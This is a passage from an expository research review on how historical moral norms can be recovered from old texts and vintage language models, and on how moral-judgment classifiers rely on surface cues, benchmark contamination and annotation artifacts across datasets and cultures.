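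This method can explain why coverage of Clinton became more negative, but it can't show whether moral norms changed. The news about him changed in 1998, but most readers presumably already disapproved of adultery and lying under oath. To detect a change in norms, a researcher would need to compare how writers in different years judged the same conduct.

### Questionnaires for eleventh-century officials

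Research on classical Chinese offers a better check, because it compares texts with something their authors did. *Surveying the Dead Minds* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts with statements from modern psychological questionnaires that people agree or disagree with. Literal translations would read nothing like classical Chinese, so a program suggests authentic old quotations similar in meaning to each statement, and the researchers discard poor matches. A language model converts the quotations and the historical text into vectors. The text's score for a trait such as traditionalism is its average similarity to the quotations for that trait.

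No labelled data existed for training the model, so Chen and colleagues used titles instead. They collected 21,539 paragraphs from 667 articles and chapters with titles such as "filial piety and fraternal duty" or "sense of shame". They trained the model to give similar vectors to paragraphs whose titles were close in meaning. Its scores correlated at only 0.30 with scores based on the titles, slightly better than GPT-4's 0.25. Some of the disagreement is probably because a paragraph isn't always about the subject in its chapter's title.

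The more convincing test concerns the New Policies, reforms that the statesman Wang Anshi introduced in the eleventh century. A historical dataset records the attitudes of 137 major officials to the reforms. Chen and colleagues scored the officials' surviving prose for traditionalism and respect for authority, expecting both to correlate with opposition. Among the 56 officials whose degree of support was known, support correlated at −0.44 with traditionalism and −0.47 with respect for authority. Among 108 officials divided more simply into opponents, neutrals and supporters, the correlations were −0.28 and −0.31.

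These officials took their positions on the reforms in the eleventh century, so the test doesn't depend entirely on modern opinion, but it does depend on a modern theory that traditional people resist reform. The scores also average all of an official's writings, which may include arguments about the reforms, so the method could partly be detecting an opinion he stated outright. And because traditionalism is a general outlook, a high score doesn't show whether an official would have blamed a particular son for disobeying his father.

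### Modern models retrained on old text

Language models can at least respond to a particular case. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built 18 of them, a small one and a large one for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. They wanted to develop training methods that follow or anticipate moral change, so that AI systems don't entrench today's moral errors, and they needed stand-ins for people of the past to test these methods on.

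Each model is a version of Llama 3, a modern language model, trained further on text from one century. The texts date from 1221 to 2022 and total 38 gigabytes. By the paper's counts, about two-thirds of this comes from a single collection of legal documents. The models were then trained to follow instructions, using modern conversations that GPT-4 had helped select as timeless and morally neutral.

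The main weakness is that Llama 3 had already learned from an enormous amount of modern text. Further training on sixteenth-century books changes which words the model is most likely to produce, but it doesn't remove what the model learned about later centuries. Qiu and colleagues' evaluations suggest that the models have only a limited ability to reflect historical trends in values.

Qiu and colleagues measure a model's values by asking it 5,104 questions based largely on modern questionnaires and moral dilemmas. They then treat the sixteenth-century model's answers as the truth about sixteenth-century values. An algorithm that scores well on their benchmark has tracked changes across a series of retrained Llama models. Whether it has also tracked historical changes in values depends on how accurately those models represent their periods.

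### Models that have read only old text

A historically bounded language model avoids this problem by learning only from text published before a chosen date. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, call such systems "vintage" language models. The largest of those released in 2026 is Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English published before 1931. According to its model card, *talkie-1930-13b-it*, the conversational version then learned from period encyclopedias, etiquette manuals and letter-writing guides how to answer questions. Finally, another language model judged its answers, and training favoured those it rated higher. This last stage could have introduced modern attitudes even though the books were old.

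Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) took more care over this step in *A Language Model from 1913*. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. When they taught it to answer questions, every answer could use only words from a passage written before 1914, apart from common function words such as "the". Modern models still helped write and select some of the examples.

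Both models often fail to describe events from their own periods. Luo and colleagues asked them about historical events and counted an answer as correct if it gave the year and some accurate detail. Talkie's conversational version answered correctly for 34.5% of events before its cutoff, and the better version of TypewriterLM for 6.2%. The models' general weakness may also cause them to misrepresent the opinions of their time.

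### Answers from period texts

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models represent the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. Nearly all the correct answers to its 866 questions come from texts of the period, because living people can't write reliably as Victorians. Each question specifies a writer or publication. One asks what the Indian nationalist historian Baman Das Basu would have said in 1922 about the British politician Thomas Macaulay's importance to Western education in India. Basu wrote that Indians had introduced it themselves before Macaulay intervened. One of the wrong answers comes from an 1882 British government report that credits Macaulay.

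The example also shows why the phrase "the norms of the time" can mislead. A single verdict for 1900 would hide disagreements between colonizers and the people they colonized, or between employers and servants, just as a single label for a country hides disagreements today.

Underwood and colleagues first measured which of several answers each model assigned the highest probability. Talkie did best of the seven models tested this way. It chose the authentic wording for 39.5% of the questions with missing text, compared with 10.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B, a much larger modern model. When models had to write their own answers, the order reversed. The table shows scores out of 100.

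| Model | Missing text | Writing a passage or line of dialogue | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, conversational version | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

Authentic passages would average about 90 in the middle column, so even the best models score well below that. They typically exaggerate, making characters say "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have and making women implausibly pious. A model that does this could also overstate how strict Victorian morals were, much as GPT-4 tends to stereotype whole countries.

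Chronologic doesn't test moral judgment directly, but Underwood and colleagues suggest an experiment that comes close. It would measure how the probability a model gives to advice from a 1910 conduct book changes as the prompt specifies different years, countries and genres. They conclude that no model they tested is accurate enough to be a firm basis for that experiment.

### Twelve moral questions for 1930 and today

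One experiment, reported in *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), compared the moral verdicts of an old model and a new one. It drew on a pool of about 420 survey questions, mostly Gallup questions first asked between 1935 and 1969. It also considered 44 questions on which opinion had changed especially strongly, taken from the General Social Survey, an American survey that began in 1972.

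A question had to make sense to readers in both 1930 and the present, and it had to ask for a moral evaluation. They rejected a question about whether smoking causes lung cancer because it asks for a fact. They also removed moral words, so that the verdict would come from the model. A 1969 question about whether sex before marriage is wrong, for instance, became an unfinished sentence that only names the act. Of the 41 questions that passed, they chose 12:

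- married women's paid work
- contraception
- the death penalty
- hitting children as punishment
- euthanasia
- abortion
- interracial marriage
- sex before marriage
- same-sex relations
- women in high political office
- police permits for buying guns
- employing an openly homosexual teacher

Talkie and GPT-5.5 each completed every sentence 25 times with a one-word judgment and then a reason. The researchers usually took the more common verdict as the model's position. The two models had opposite positions on 10 of the 12 questions. For example, Talkie's verdict on the death penalty for murder was "justifiable". Its verdict on interracial marriage was "unsuccessful", which is closer to a prediction than a moral judgment, and its stated reason was that racial differences disturb a marriage.

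Yakura and colleagues describe the questions as a sample of contested positions, and the selection from the General Social Survey favoured issues on which opinion had moved, so ten out of 12 is not an estimate of how much morality has changed since 1930. They also had to force GPT-5.5 to take a position, because 94 of its first 300 answers only commented on the question. Wording could also mislead Talkie, which interpreted "end a pregnancy" as giving birth until the researchers added "deliberately".

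For the eight Gallup questions, they could compare Talkie's verdict with the majority in the oldest available poll. The two agreed on five. Someone who tossed a coin for each question would agree on five or more with probability

(56 + 28 + 8 + 1) / 256 ≈ 0.36,

so this result is weak evidence that Talkie reflects period opinion. If abortion is left out, because the 1962 poll asked only about particular circumstances, the agreement is five of seven, which a coin would equal or beat 23% of the time. The comparison is also imperfect as a test of Talkie, since some of the polls date from decades after its cutoff. Yakura and colleagues write that no survey from the 1930s exists for these topics, but their own questions on married women's work and contraception come from 1936 polls.

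The verdicts were only material for the main experiment, in which 240 people living now in the United States and Britain talked with one of the models and predicted its verdicts. After using Talkie, participants lowered their rating of how much people 100 years ago valued kindness and honesty from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale. With GPT-5.5, the rating fell only from 5.54 to 5.39. Talkie evidently changed participants' view of the past, but the experiment doesn't show that the new view was more accurate. None of the 12 questions was about kindness or honesty in general.

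Yakura and colleagues warn against treating Talkie's answers as what "people in 1930" believed. They describe the model as an extension of what people wrote and what survived.

A researcher could use the same polls to test classifiers trained on ETHICS or AITA directly, by having them judge the practices in the old questions and comparing their verdicts with the majority opinions of the time. None of these studies does this or tests such a classifier against any other judgments made in the period. A fair test would also need ordinary wrongs such as theft and cruelty, on which opinion may have changed little, because the 12 contested questions alone would make the past look more foreign than it was. Consensus filtering can cause the opposite error, making two countries look more alike than they are.

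### Survival, scanning and leakage

All of these methods depend on which texts survive. Harvard's library collections supply 97.7% of TypewriterLM's training text. Underwood and colleagues note that published writing over-represents elite experience, and they deliberately added books by women and the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man to their sources. A larger corpus doesn't fix this imbalance if the extra books come from the same kinds of writers. Print also doesn't directly measure how common an opinion was, because one prolific author can contribute more text than thousands of people who never published.

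Scanning adds errors to old texts. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) assembled 3.1 billion words of Polish published between 1800 and 1918 and checked a sample by hand. In the sample, 45% of passages were too damaged to correct. In the legible text, 0.68% of characters were wrong, or about four in a 600-character passage. This error rate is tolerable for tracking a common word across millions of pages, but a single wrong letter can change a classifier's verdict on a passage, as with "shame" and "shave" in the story about the elder's beard.

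Scanning errors can also corrupt the dates these methods rely on. In one encyclopedia the software read 1289 as 1989, which made a period text look modern. The opposite mistake is more serious because it lets later text into the corpus. Kocur found 13 scans that the archive's date field had not flagged, from collections of modern books still in copyright. Even after cleaning, the corpus included 11 volumes of Proust in a Polish translation from the late 1930s. Kocur estimates that 0.04% to 0.38% of the training text is later material from the literary library that supplied the translation.

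Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to journals that libraries had catalogued by the year of their first volume, which let later volumes pass the date filter. As a result, a model whose training data was meant to end in 1913 could describe the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Such leaks seem rare, since the conversational versions of Talkie and TypewriterLM gave accurate information about only 0.9% and 0.6% of the events after their cutoffs. But they could describe only 53% and 20% of the events before their cutoffs, so the test would miss many leaked facts that the models couldn't reproduce.

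Leaked values are harder to detect than leaked facts. Nobody in 1913 could have known about events in 1964, but few moral opinions are impossible for a given year. If TypewriterLM approved of votes for women, it could have learned that opinion from a suffragist's pamphlet of 1910 or from a misdated journal of 1970, and the opinion alone wouldn't show which.

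## How much accuracy comes from surface cues?

Surface cues, such as the lurid verbs that crowdworkers may choose for wrong acts, can let a model give the right answer for the wrong reason, as leaked text can. They affect classifiers of present-day English too. Researchers estimate how much accuracy depends on these cues by removing them, or by changing the wording and checking whether the verdict changes.

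### Four tests

The table applies four common tests to an invented scenario labeled "wrong": "Dan took his sister's car without asking. She missed her shift."

| Test | What researchers do | Example | Sign of a surface cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial-input baseline | Remove the part that should decide the label | "She missed her shift." | Accuracy stays well above chance |
| Lexical-bias split | Test only on scenarios without the words that best predict the label | Scenarios without words such as "secretly" or "lied" | Accuracy falls |
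| Contrast set | Change a few words so that the correct label changes | "Dan took his sister's car after asking. She missed her shift." | The verdict stays the same |
| Label-preserving rewrite | Change the wording or an irrelevant detail | "Ben took his sister's car without asking. She missed her shift." | The verdict changes |

An example from outside morality shows how much surface cues can inflate accuracy. *Shortcutted Commonsense* (Branco et al., 2021) describes a test of argument reasoning on which BERT scored 77%, close to the 80% that untrained people reached. The word "not" alone predicted the answer better than chance. When researchers added examples that cancelled out such patterns, BERT's accuracy fell to chance.

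A partial-input baseline shows only that a cue is available. Models chose between a fable's moral and its opposite almost as well without the fable, but that doesn't prove they didn't use the fable when they had it. Contrast sets and rewrites test reliance on cues more directly, because the model is given the whole scenario.

### Moral Stories without the telltale words

*Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020) tested whether RoBERTa-large could tell moral actions from immoral ones. In one story, the norm is to keep pets on a leash, and James wants to tire out his dog. He either walks her on the leash or lets her run free. The crowdworkers who wrote the stories had instructions to avoid morally charged words such as "steal" in the actions, so that the wording would reveal less about which action was immoral.

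Emelin and colleagues divided the stories into training and test sets in three ways:

- **Distant norms.** The test stories are based on the norms least similar to the others in the dataset, so the classifier has not already seen nearly the same rule.
- **Lexical bias.** They listed 100 words that occur mostly in moral or mostly in immoral actions. Training stories contain 2.6 of these words on average, and test stories contain none.
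- **Minimal pairs.** The test stories are those in which the moral and immoral actions have the most similar wording.

The table shows accuracy in percent, where guessing would score 50%.

| What the classifier receives | Distant norms | Lexical bias | Minimal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action only | 84 | 79 | 80 |
| Action and norm | 92 | 88 | 87 |
| Action, norm, situation and intention | 93 | 92 | 90 |
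| All of these and the consequence | 99 | 99 | 99 |

When given only the action, the classifier was five points less accurate on stories without the 100 words than on stories with distant norms. It still did much better than chance, so those words can't explain most of its accuracy. But this is a rough estimate, because the training stories also differ between the splits, and many weaker cues remain after removing 100 words. The two actions in the minimal pairs also differ more than the name suggests. Their average edit distance was 0.46 in the test stories and 0.85 in the training stories, on a scale where identical sentences score 0.

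Adding the norm raised accuracy by seven to nine points. This is probably a real improvement in judgment, since letting a dog run free isn't obviously wrong until someone mentions the leash rule. Adding the situation and intention helped most on the lexical-bias split, where fewer words hinted at the answer.

The near-perfect scores with the consequence are less impressive because workers usually gave moral actions happy consequences and immoral ones unhappy ones. For example, James's dog comes home exhausted in one version, and in the other she jumps on a pedestrian who threatens to call animal control. When Emelin and colleagues gave the classifier only the action and its consequence, without the norm or context, accuracy was still 98% to 99%. The classifier could get nearly every label right by judging whether the consequence was pleasant.

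### Small edits to the stories

Fitzgerald (2024), in *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, tested a similar classifier that received the whole story, including the consequence. Fitzgerald edited examples from the first 333 rows of Moral Stories. Some edits reversed the correct label by changing the facts, and the others were supposed to leave the label unchanged.

| Edit | Should the verdict change? | Examples | Accuracy |
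|---|---|---|---|
| None (original test set) | – | 2,000 | 99.6% |
| Names or genders swapped | No | 324 | 100% |
| Norm replaced | No | 333 | 98.2% |
| False moral comment added | No | 227 | 77.1% |
| Action described in loaded terms | No | 101 | 59.4% |
| Facts changed | Yes | 188 | 51.6% |

In one edit that changed the facts, a child gives classmates candy cigarettes instead of real ones. The classifier judged 51.6% of these edits correctly. It had been almost perfect on the original test set, so it probably kept its old verdict for about half of the edits. It did worst when only an object changed, getting six of 23 right.

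Many of these errors may occur because the classifier relies on the story's consequence. If an edit changes what the child hands out but keeps the unhappy ending, such a classifier will still output "immoral". Relying on the ending would also explain why replacing the norm made so little difference. Fitzgerald suggests that norms matter more during training than during prediction, but the classifier may not have needed the norm to predict the label.

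The 98.2% is also a doubtful success. Emelin and colleagues define an action as moral or immoral relative to the norm supplied with it, but Fitzgerald kept the old label even when the new norm contradicted the old one. A classifier that followed the new norm would then have been marked wrong.

The false comments are clearer evidence than the loaded descriptions that the classifier relies on surface cues. In one example, Sam "behaves morally" by shooting a man who took his parking space. Comments of this kind misled the classifier in nearly a quarter of cases. A loaded description might change "throwing away children's clothes" to throwing away clothes that could have gone to poor children. Fitzgerald acknowledges that people might judge some of the rewritten actions differently, so a changed verdict isn't necessarily an error.

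Fitzgerald reports overall accuracy of 83.7%, but this matches the separate results only if it includes the harmless name and gender swaps. Accuracy was 64% for false comments, loaded descriptions and changed facts together. One person made all the edits, and the figure for changed facts, based on 188 examples, has a margin of error of about seven points.

The perfect score on gender swaps doesn't extend to prompted models. In *Evaluating Gender Bias of LLMs in Making Morality Judgements*, Bajaj, Lei and colleagues (2024) used Moral Stories, ETHICS and Social Chemistry to make 908 pairs of stories that differed in the main character's gender. Each of the ten models they tested gave the two stories different verdicts in 6% to 24% of pairs, usually favouring the woman. However, they had used GPT-3.5 to search about 166,000 candidates for stories likely to produce such differences, so the rate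 for ordinary stories should be much lower.

### How the hard ETHICS test was filtered

Hendrycks and colleagues selected the Hard Test scenarios with a procedure called adversarial filtration, which has five steps:

1. Divide the candidate examples into 80% for training and 20% for testing.
2. Train compressed versions of BERT and RoBERTa on the larger part.
3. Record each model's loss on every test example. The loss is −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct label. It is 0.11 when *p* is 0.9 and 2.30 when *p* is 0.1.
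4. Repeat with five different divisions and average the two models' losses for each example.
5. Put the examples with the highest losses in the Hard Test set, and draw the ordinary test set from the rest.

The table shows accuracy on the commonsense part, in percent.

| Model | Ordinary test | Hard test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word averaging | 62.9 | 44.0 | 18.9 |
| GPT-3, with examples in the prompt | 73.3 | 66.0 | 7.3 |
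| BERT-base | 86.5 | 48.7 | 37.8 |
| BERT-large | 88.5 | 51.1 | 37.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.4 | 63.4 | 27.0 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 85.1 | 59.0 | 26.1 |

The word-averaging model ignores word order, so it can't distinguish "I hit him after he thanked me" from "he thanked me after I hit him". On the ordinary test it still scored 12.9 points above chance, about a third of RoBERTa-large's 40.4, so a simple model of vocabulary can account for some of the accuracy but not most of it. On the hard test it scored below chance, presumably because the filter selected scenarios where the usual associations between words and labels were misleading.

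GPT-3's much smaller drop also suggests that the other models relied on cues in the training data. GPT-3 was given at most 32 labelled examples, too few to learn many of the dataset's patterns, while the others were trained on thousands. ALBERT's drop was large even though neither filtering model was a version of ALBERT. But ALBERT is similar in design to BERT, so it may get the same examples wrong for reasons unrelated to these cues.

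The drops also can't be attributed entirely to surface cues. A scenario can have a high loss because its moral point is subtle or because its label is wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues ran an extra consensus check on the ordinary test set but don't mention one for the hard set, which may therefore contain more wrong labels. If 10% of the hard set's labels were wrong, a perfect judge would score only 90%.

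Individual examples show what kind of wording matters. BERT-base gave a 97% probability of clear wrongdoing when the narrator converted human bodies into atoms for paperclips, but only 59% when the narrator had been asked to make paperclips and "complied" by using atoms from human bodies. The second scenario adds new information, the request, though this hardly excuses the act.

### Which words moved Delphi's verdicts

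Researchers could test Delphi only through its public website, so they rephrased their questions and compared the answers. In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, they report that Delphi labeled pulling the switch in the trolley problem acceptable, but not pushing the man off the footbridge. They suggest that "push him" sounds more violent than "pull the switch". But people draw a similar distinction, so this difference alone isn't evidence of a surface cue.

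Other changes in wording are harder to defend:

- Delphi disagreed with the statement that following society's traditions can never make an action wrong. It also disagreed that an action that follows those traditions may be wrong. One of these statements must be true.
- On a ten-point scale based on ten phrasings, it scored 3.5 for the view that religious traditions justify an action and 10 for the view that scripture does.
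- It nearly always agreed with statements such as "Sometimes I am proud of my country". People usually take "sometimes" to imply "but not always", but Delphi apparently treated it as a weaker form of "always".

Delphi's answers were also firmer for actions than for omissions. It classified torturing an innocent person to stop a bomb as wrong, but refusing to torture the person as discretionary, with the comment "It's expected." This could reflect a moral distinction between doing harm and allowing it, or training data in which people mostly judge actions.

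Delphi also tended to condemn unusual behaviour. It judged 11 of 16 breaches of convention wrong, including putting ketchup on a chicken Caesar salad. The 330 people who had rated these breaches gave them an average wrongness rating of only 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 4. Delphi may have learned to associate strange or unpleasant behaviour with condemnation. The labels could also be responsible, since its training data mixed judgments about manners with judgments about morals.

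### Irrelevant passages before a question

Newer models are also sensitive to irrelevant text. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short passages before moral questions and measured how the answer probabilities changed. The passages described pleasant experiences such as a picnic, neutral ones such as getting ready for work, or unpleasant ones such as a foul smell.

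When both options broke a moral rule, as in a choice about assisted suicide, the passages changed the probability of choosing an action by an average of 10 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model. The passages also affected some clear cases, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run. In these cases, unpleasant passages lowered Llama 3.2 3B's probability of choosing the moral action by 30 points.

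The unpleasantness accounted for less than half of that drop. Compared with neutral passages, unpleasant ones lowered the probability by no more than nine points in any model, so adding any text at all probably had a larger effect on Llama. Tone clearly mattered on 500 situations from the Commonsense Norm Bank, where unpleasant passages raised Gemma 3 4B's probability of answering "wrong" by 48 points compared with no passage and by 53 compared with neutral ones. On AITA posts, the average shifts reached 28 points, but their direction varied between models.

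A shift in probability doesn't always change the verdict. If the probability of "wrong" falls from 0.95 to 0.65, "wrong" is still the more likely of two answers. For the Norm Bank and AITA, Shaw and colleagues also put the passage in the system prompt, where developers normally put instructions, so treating it as relevant was somewhat reasonable.

Telling models to ignore irrelevant context didn't consistently help, and letting Qwen3 4B reason first made little difference. In one case, Qwen3 4B reasoned that a bad experience with a messy roommate might affect what the person would do next, but that concerns likely behaviour rather than right behaviour. Irrelevant context shifted GPT-4.1's judgments less than those of the other text models, which have only three or four billion parameters, so the largest shifts are weak evidence about the strongest current models.

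### Rewritten AITA posts

Larger models also changed their verdicts when conflicts were retold. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* used Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite 2,939 posts from early 2025. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B then chose among five verdicts. The study also varied the instructions while leaving the text unchanged.

| Change | Verdicts that changed, average | Range across models |
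|---|---|---|
| Trivial edits, such as mentioning the weather | 7.5% | 7.1–8.2% |
| Added comments that blame or defend the narrator | 10.8% | 10.0–12.1% |
| Different point of view or style of narration | 24.3% | 17.2–30.2% |
| Reasons requested before the verdict | 22.8% | 13–30% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% | 11–39% |
| No instructions, only the story | 55.0% | 47–69% |

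For comparison, the models' verdicts varied across three identical runs on 8.3% of the original posts, so the researchers treat the effect of trivial edits as noise. But the 8.3% counts a post if any one of its three runs differed, and only 2.8% of individual runs departed from the majority verdict. Trivial edits probably do have a small effect, especially on GPT-4.1, which changed 7.3% of its verdicts after these edits but varied across runs on only 3.9% of the original posts.

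Retelling a post in the third person changed 27.3% of verdicts. Keeping the first person but removing the forum's conventions, for instance by replacing "AITA" with "Am I at fault", changed 21.3%. Much of the effect may therefore come from whether a story looks like an AITA post. A model that has read many such posts may have learned how the forum usually votes, which would help less with the same conflict in a novel or a letter. The instructions also varied with the format, so the change in narration may not explain the whole effect.

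Narrators' comments about themselves had smaller effects. Adding that most people thought the narrator had overreacted raised the share of verdicts blaming only the narrator by 4.3 points. Other people's opinions can be relevant evidence, so not every such change is a mistake. A sentence of self-defence, such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here", unexpectedly raised the share too, by 1.9 points. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which often made her anxious. With that sentence added, three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him.

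The researchers conclude that the format of the task matters more than the wording of the story. The table supports this less clearly than it seems to, because its two sets of percentages come from different samples. The sample used to test instructions had equal numbers of four verdicts. In the full set, more than half of the verdicts were that the other person was to blame, and those verdicts were the most stable. The 55% for stories without instructions also includes errors by the program that converted free-form advice into verdicts. Two people who did the same conversion agreed on only 66% of a sample.

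Moving the same instructions to another part of the prompt shouldn't change a model's verdict on who was at fault. Models designed to reason at length had this problem too, changing 19.4% of their verdicts when the instructions varied. All of these models have since been replaced. When two studies of transfer use different prompts, part of the difference in their results may come from the prompts.

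### Memorized benchmarks

A model can also score well because the test was in its training data. *WinoWhat* (2025) describes several degrees of this contamination, from training on information about a benchmark to training on its questions and answers. Memorizing a scenario helps only with that scenario or close copies of it, while a surface cue also helps with new scenarios written in a similar way. Either memorization or surface cues can look like transfer. For example, a model that has memorized ETHICS and a Japanese dataset can score well on both without applying anything it learned from one to the other.

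*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) looked for contamination in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. In a sample of 513 questions, 13.8% were contaminated. The share was 66.7% for philosophy, but that may be only six of nine questions, since an even sample would have nine per subject. The estimated benefit from contamination was a modest 3 to 5.4 percentage points, depending on the category.

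The same study reworded 100 questions to refer to their subjects indirectly. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.0 points across six models, and by 19.8 points on ethics questions. Memorization could explain the larger fall, but indirect wording may also make ethics questions harder to understand. The 100 questions cover six subject areas, so the estimate for ethics depends on very few of them.

MMLU includes moral scenarios much like the short ones in ETHICS. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) quotes one about whether two narrators did something clearly wrong by ordinary US standards in 2020. One left a hotel iron on for the housekeepers to deal with, and the other abandoned their family. A language model rewrote this question to avoid contamination, but the new version was about the philosophical definition of moral wrong, and a human expert rejected the model's answer to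 it. A lower score on a rewritten benchmark can therefore come from bad rewriting.

New scenarios with unpublished labels are safer for testing because models are less likely to have seen them in training. The AITA study used posts from early 2025 for this reason, but this precaution becomes less effective as developers train new models on newer text.

### When a cue is legitimate

Some surface cues are good evidence of wrongdoing. The word "stole" predicts the label "wrong" because stealing is usually wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the same kind of expectation when they label "I broke into a building" as wrong, although a firefighter might have a good reason to do it. Emelin and colleagues defend the unhappy consequences in Moral Stories as mostly true to life. If accuracy falls after such words or consequences are removed, that may therefore show only that the classifier has lost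 useful information.

Contrast sets address this objection by keeping the cue and changing the facts that normally make it reliable. Suppose "stole" appears in 100 scenarios and 95 of them are labelled morally wrong. A classifier that predicts "wrong" whenever it sees the word will be right 95% of the time. A researcher then writes a partner for each scenario that keeps "stole" but reverses the label. For example, "I stole a shopper's wallet" might become "I stole a shopper's wallet in the school play". The classifier predicts "wrong" for both versions, so it is right about exactly one in each pair, and its accuracy over all 200 scenarios is 50%.

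A classifier that uses "stole" sensibly would label the theft wrong and the performance acceptable. The test therefore penalizes a classifier for failing to use the rest of the sentence, not for using the word. By this standard, the errors on Fitzgerald's changed facts are more serious than the five-point difference on the lexical-bias split. The 2026 studies of distractors and rewritten posts don't include this test, because they mostly check whether irrelevant changes alter a model's judgment, not whether relevant ones do.

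The edits can also introduce new cues. If the harmless version in many pairs includes "after asking", a classifier trained on some of the pairs could learn to label actions acceptable when it finds that phrase. It would then pass the test on the remaining pairs, but still label "Dan took his sister's car after asking his friend to distract her" acceptable.

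## How can shared morality be told apart from shared artifacts?

Changing the facts around a word such as "stole" can show whether a classifier relies on that word. It is harder to explain why a classifier trained on one country's judgments also predicts another's. At least three explanations fit, and they lead to different expectations about how well the classifier would do in a third country.

### Three explanations for good transfer

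Shared morality is the most hopeful explanation when a classifier works across cultures. People in very different societies condemn stealing from their own group and accept self-defence as an excuse. A classifier trained on American labels could learn distinctions based on harm, consent and ownership that also hold in Japanese scenarios. This could explain why GPT-4 Turbo, trained mostly on English text, matched 94% of the labels in JCM, the Japanese counterpart to the short ETHICS scenarios.

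Shared artifacts could produce the same result. Jinnai notes that JCM's short sentences were collected using the ETHICS procedure. Crowdworkers who receive similar instructions may signal wrongdoing in similar ways, for instance with an unhappy ending or an absurd object. A model that learned those signals would do well on both datasets without learning either community's morality. Fitzgerald's edits to Moral Stories make this a serious possibility, because a nearly perfect classifier misjudged about half of the stories once their facts had changed.

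The remaining explanation is that the model has learned one community's morality. A model that copies American opinion will also match Japanese opinion wherever Americans and Japanese people agree, and benchmarks consist mostly of cases on which people agree. *Agentic Large Language Models* distinguishes agreement with a "Western, Anglophone moral consensus" from moral competence that holds across cultures.

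The table shows what each explanation predicts for a model trained on the judgments of community A and tested in community B.

| Test | Shared morality | Shared artifacts | A's morality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios on which A and B agree | High accuracy | High accuracy if the usual cues are present | High accuracy |
| Disputed scenarios | Takes neither side consistently | Follows the verdict the writer had in mind | Follows A |
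| Edits that reverse both communities' verdicts | Verdict changes | Verdict often stays the same | Verdict changes |
| Unrelated dataset from A | High accuracy | Accuracy falls | High accuracy |

These models are idealized, and a real classifier could combine all three. The first prediction for disputed scenarios is only approximate, because a principle that both communities accept may still favour one side.

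### Why overall accuracy can mislead

Suppose A and B agree on 939 of 1,000 scenarios, the rate at which the Indian panel matched the ETHICS labels. The table compares three invented models.

| Model | Agreed scenarios correct | Disputed scenarios matching B | Score on A's labels | Score on B's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect copy of A | 100% | 0% | 100% | 93.9% |
| Shared morality only | 95% | 50% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
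| Adapted to B | 90% | 100% | 84.5% | 90.6% |

The copy of A gets the highest score on B's labels although it is wrong about all 61 scenarios on which B disagrees with A. The model adapted to B gets all 61 right but scores lowest, because it makes about 94 mistakes on the scenarios where A and B agree. It would need to get 93.5% of those right to match the copy's score. A researcher who wants a model that follows B's distinctive norms could therefore choose the wrong one.

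If *a* is the share of scenarios on which the communities agree, *g* is accuracy on those scenarios, and *d* is the share of disputed scenarios on which the model matches B, then

score on B = *ag* + (1 − *a*)*d*

score on A = *ag* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*).

Subtracting the second from the first removes *g*:

score on B − score on A = (1 − *a*)(2*d* − 1).

For the copy of A the difference is −6.1 points, so *d* is 0. For the model adapted to B it is +6.1 points, so *d* is 1. Two overall scores are therefore enough to calculate *d*, which can't be determined from one alone, provided that both communities judged the same scenarios and only two verdicts were possible.

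Some of the 61 disputes may be labelling mistakes. If A and B agreed about everything but each label had an independent 3.15% chance of being wrong, the labels would still differ on 2 × 0.0315 × 0.9685, or 6.1%, of the scenarios. New panels from both communities should therefore judge the disputed scenarios again. If all 61 were random errors, only about four would still be disputed. This check would not catch disputes caused by ambiguous idioms, because new readers would misunderstand them too. The researchers should therefore also ask readers to explain what happened in the story.

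Relabelling may leave few scenarios on which A and B really disagree. If 20 remain and a model matches B on half of them, the margin of error on that match rate is about 22 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish the model from a copy of A, but not from a model that matches B 65% of the time. It would be better to seek out disputed scenarios than to rely on those in a benchmark built around consensus.

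The relabelling of ETHICS by Indian annotators comes closest to this test, but Hendrycks and colleagues used it to measure agreement between people, not to score models on the scenarios where the panels disagreed.

### Separating writers, judges and languages

A more complete experiment would collect scenarios from writers in both communities, have people from both communities judge every scenario, and give the model each scenario in both languages. This makes eight combinations of writers' community, judges' community and language.

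The scenarios that groups A and B judge differently are again the most informative. If a model trained on A's judgments makes predictions that match A's no matter who wrote the scenario, it has probably learned A's morality. If its predictions match A's judgments on scenarios by A's writers and B's judgments on scenarios by B's writers, artifacts are the better explanation. Crowdworkers often know the intended label before they write, so their wording can reveal their verdict.

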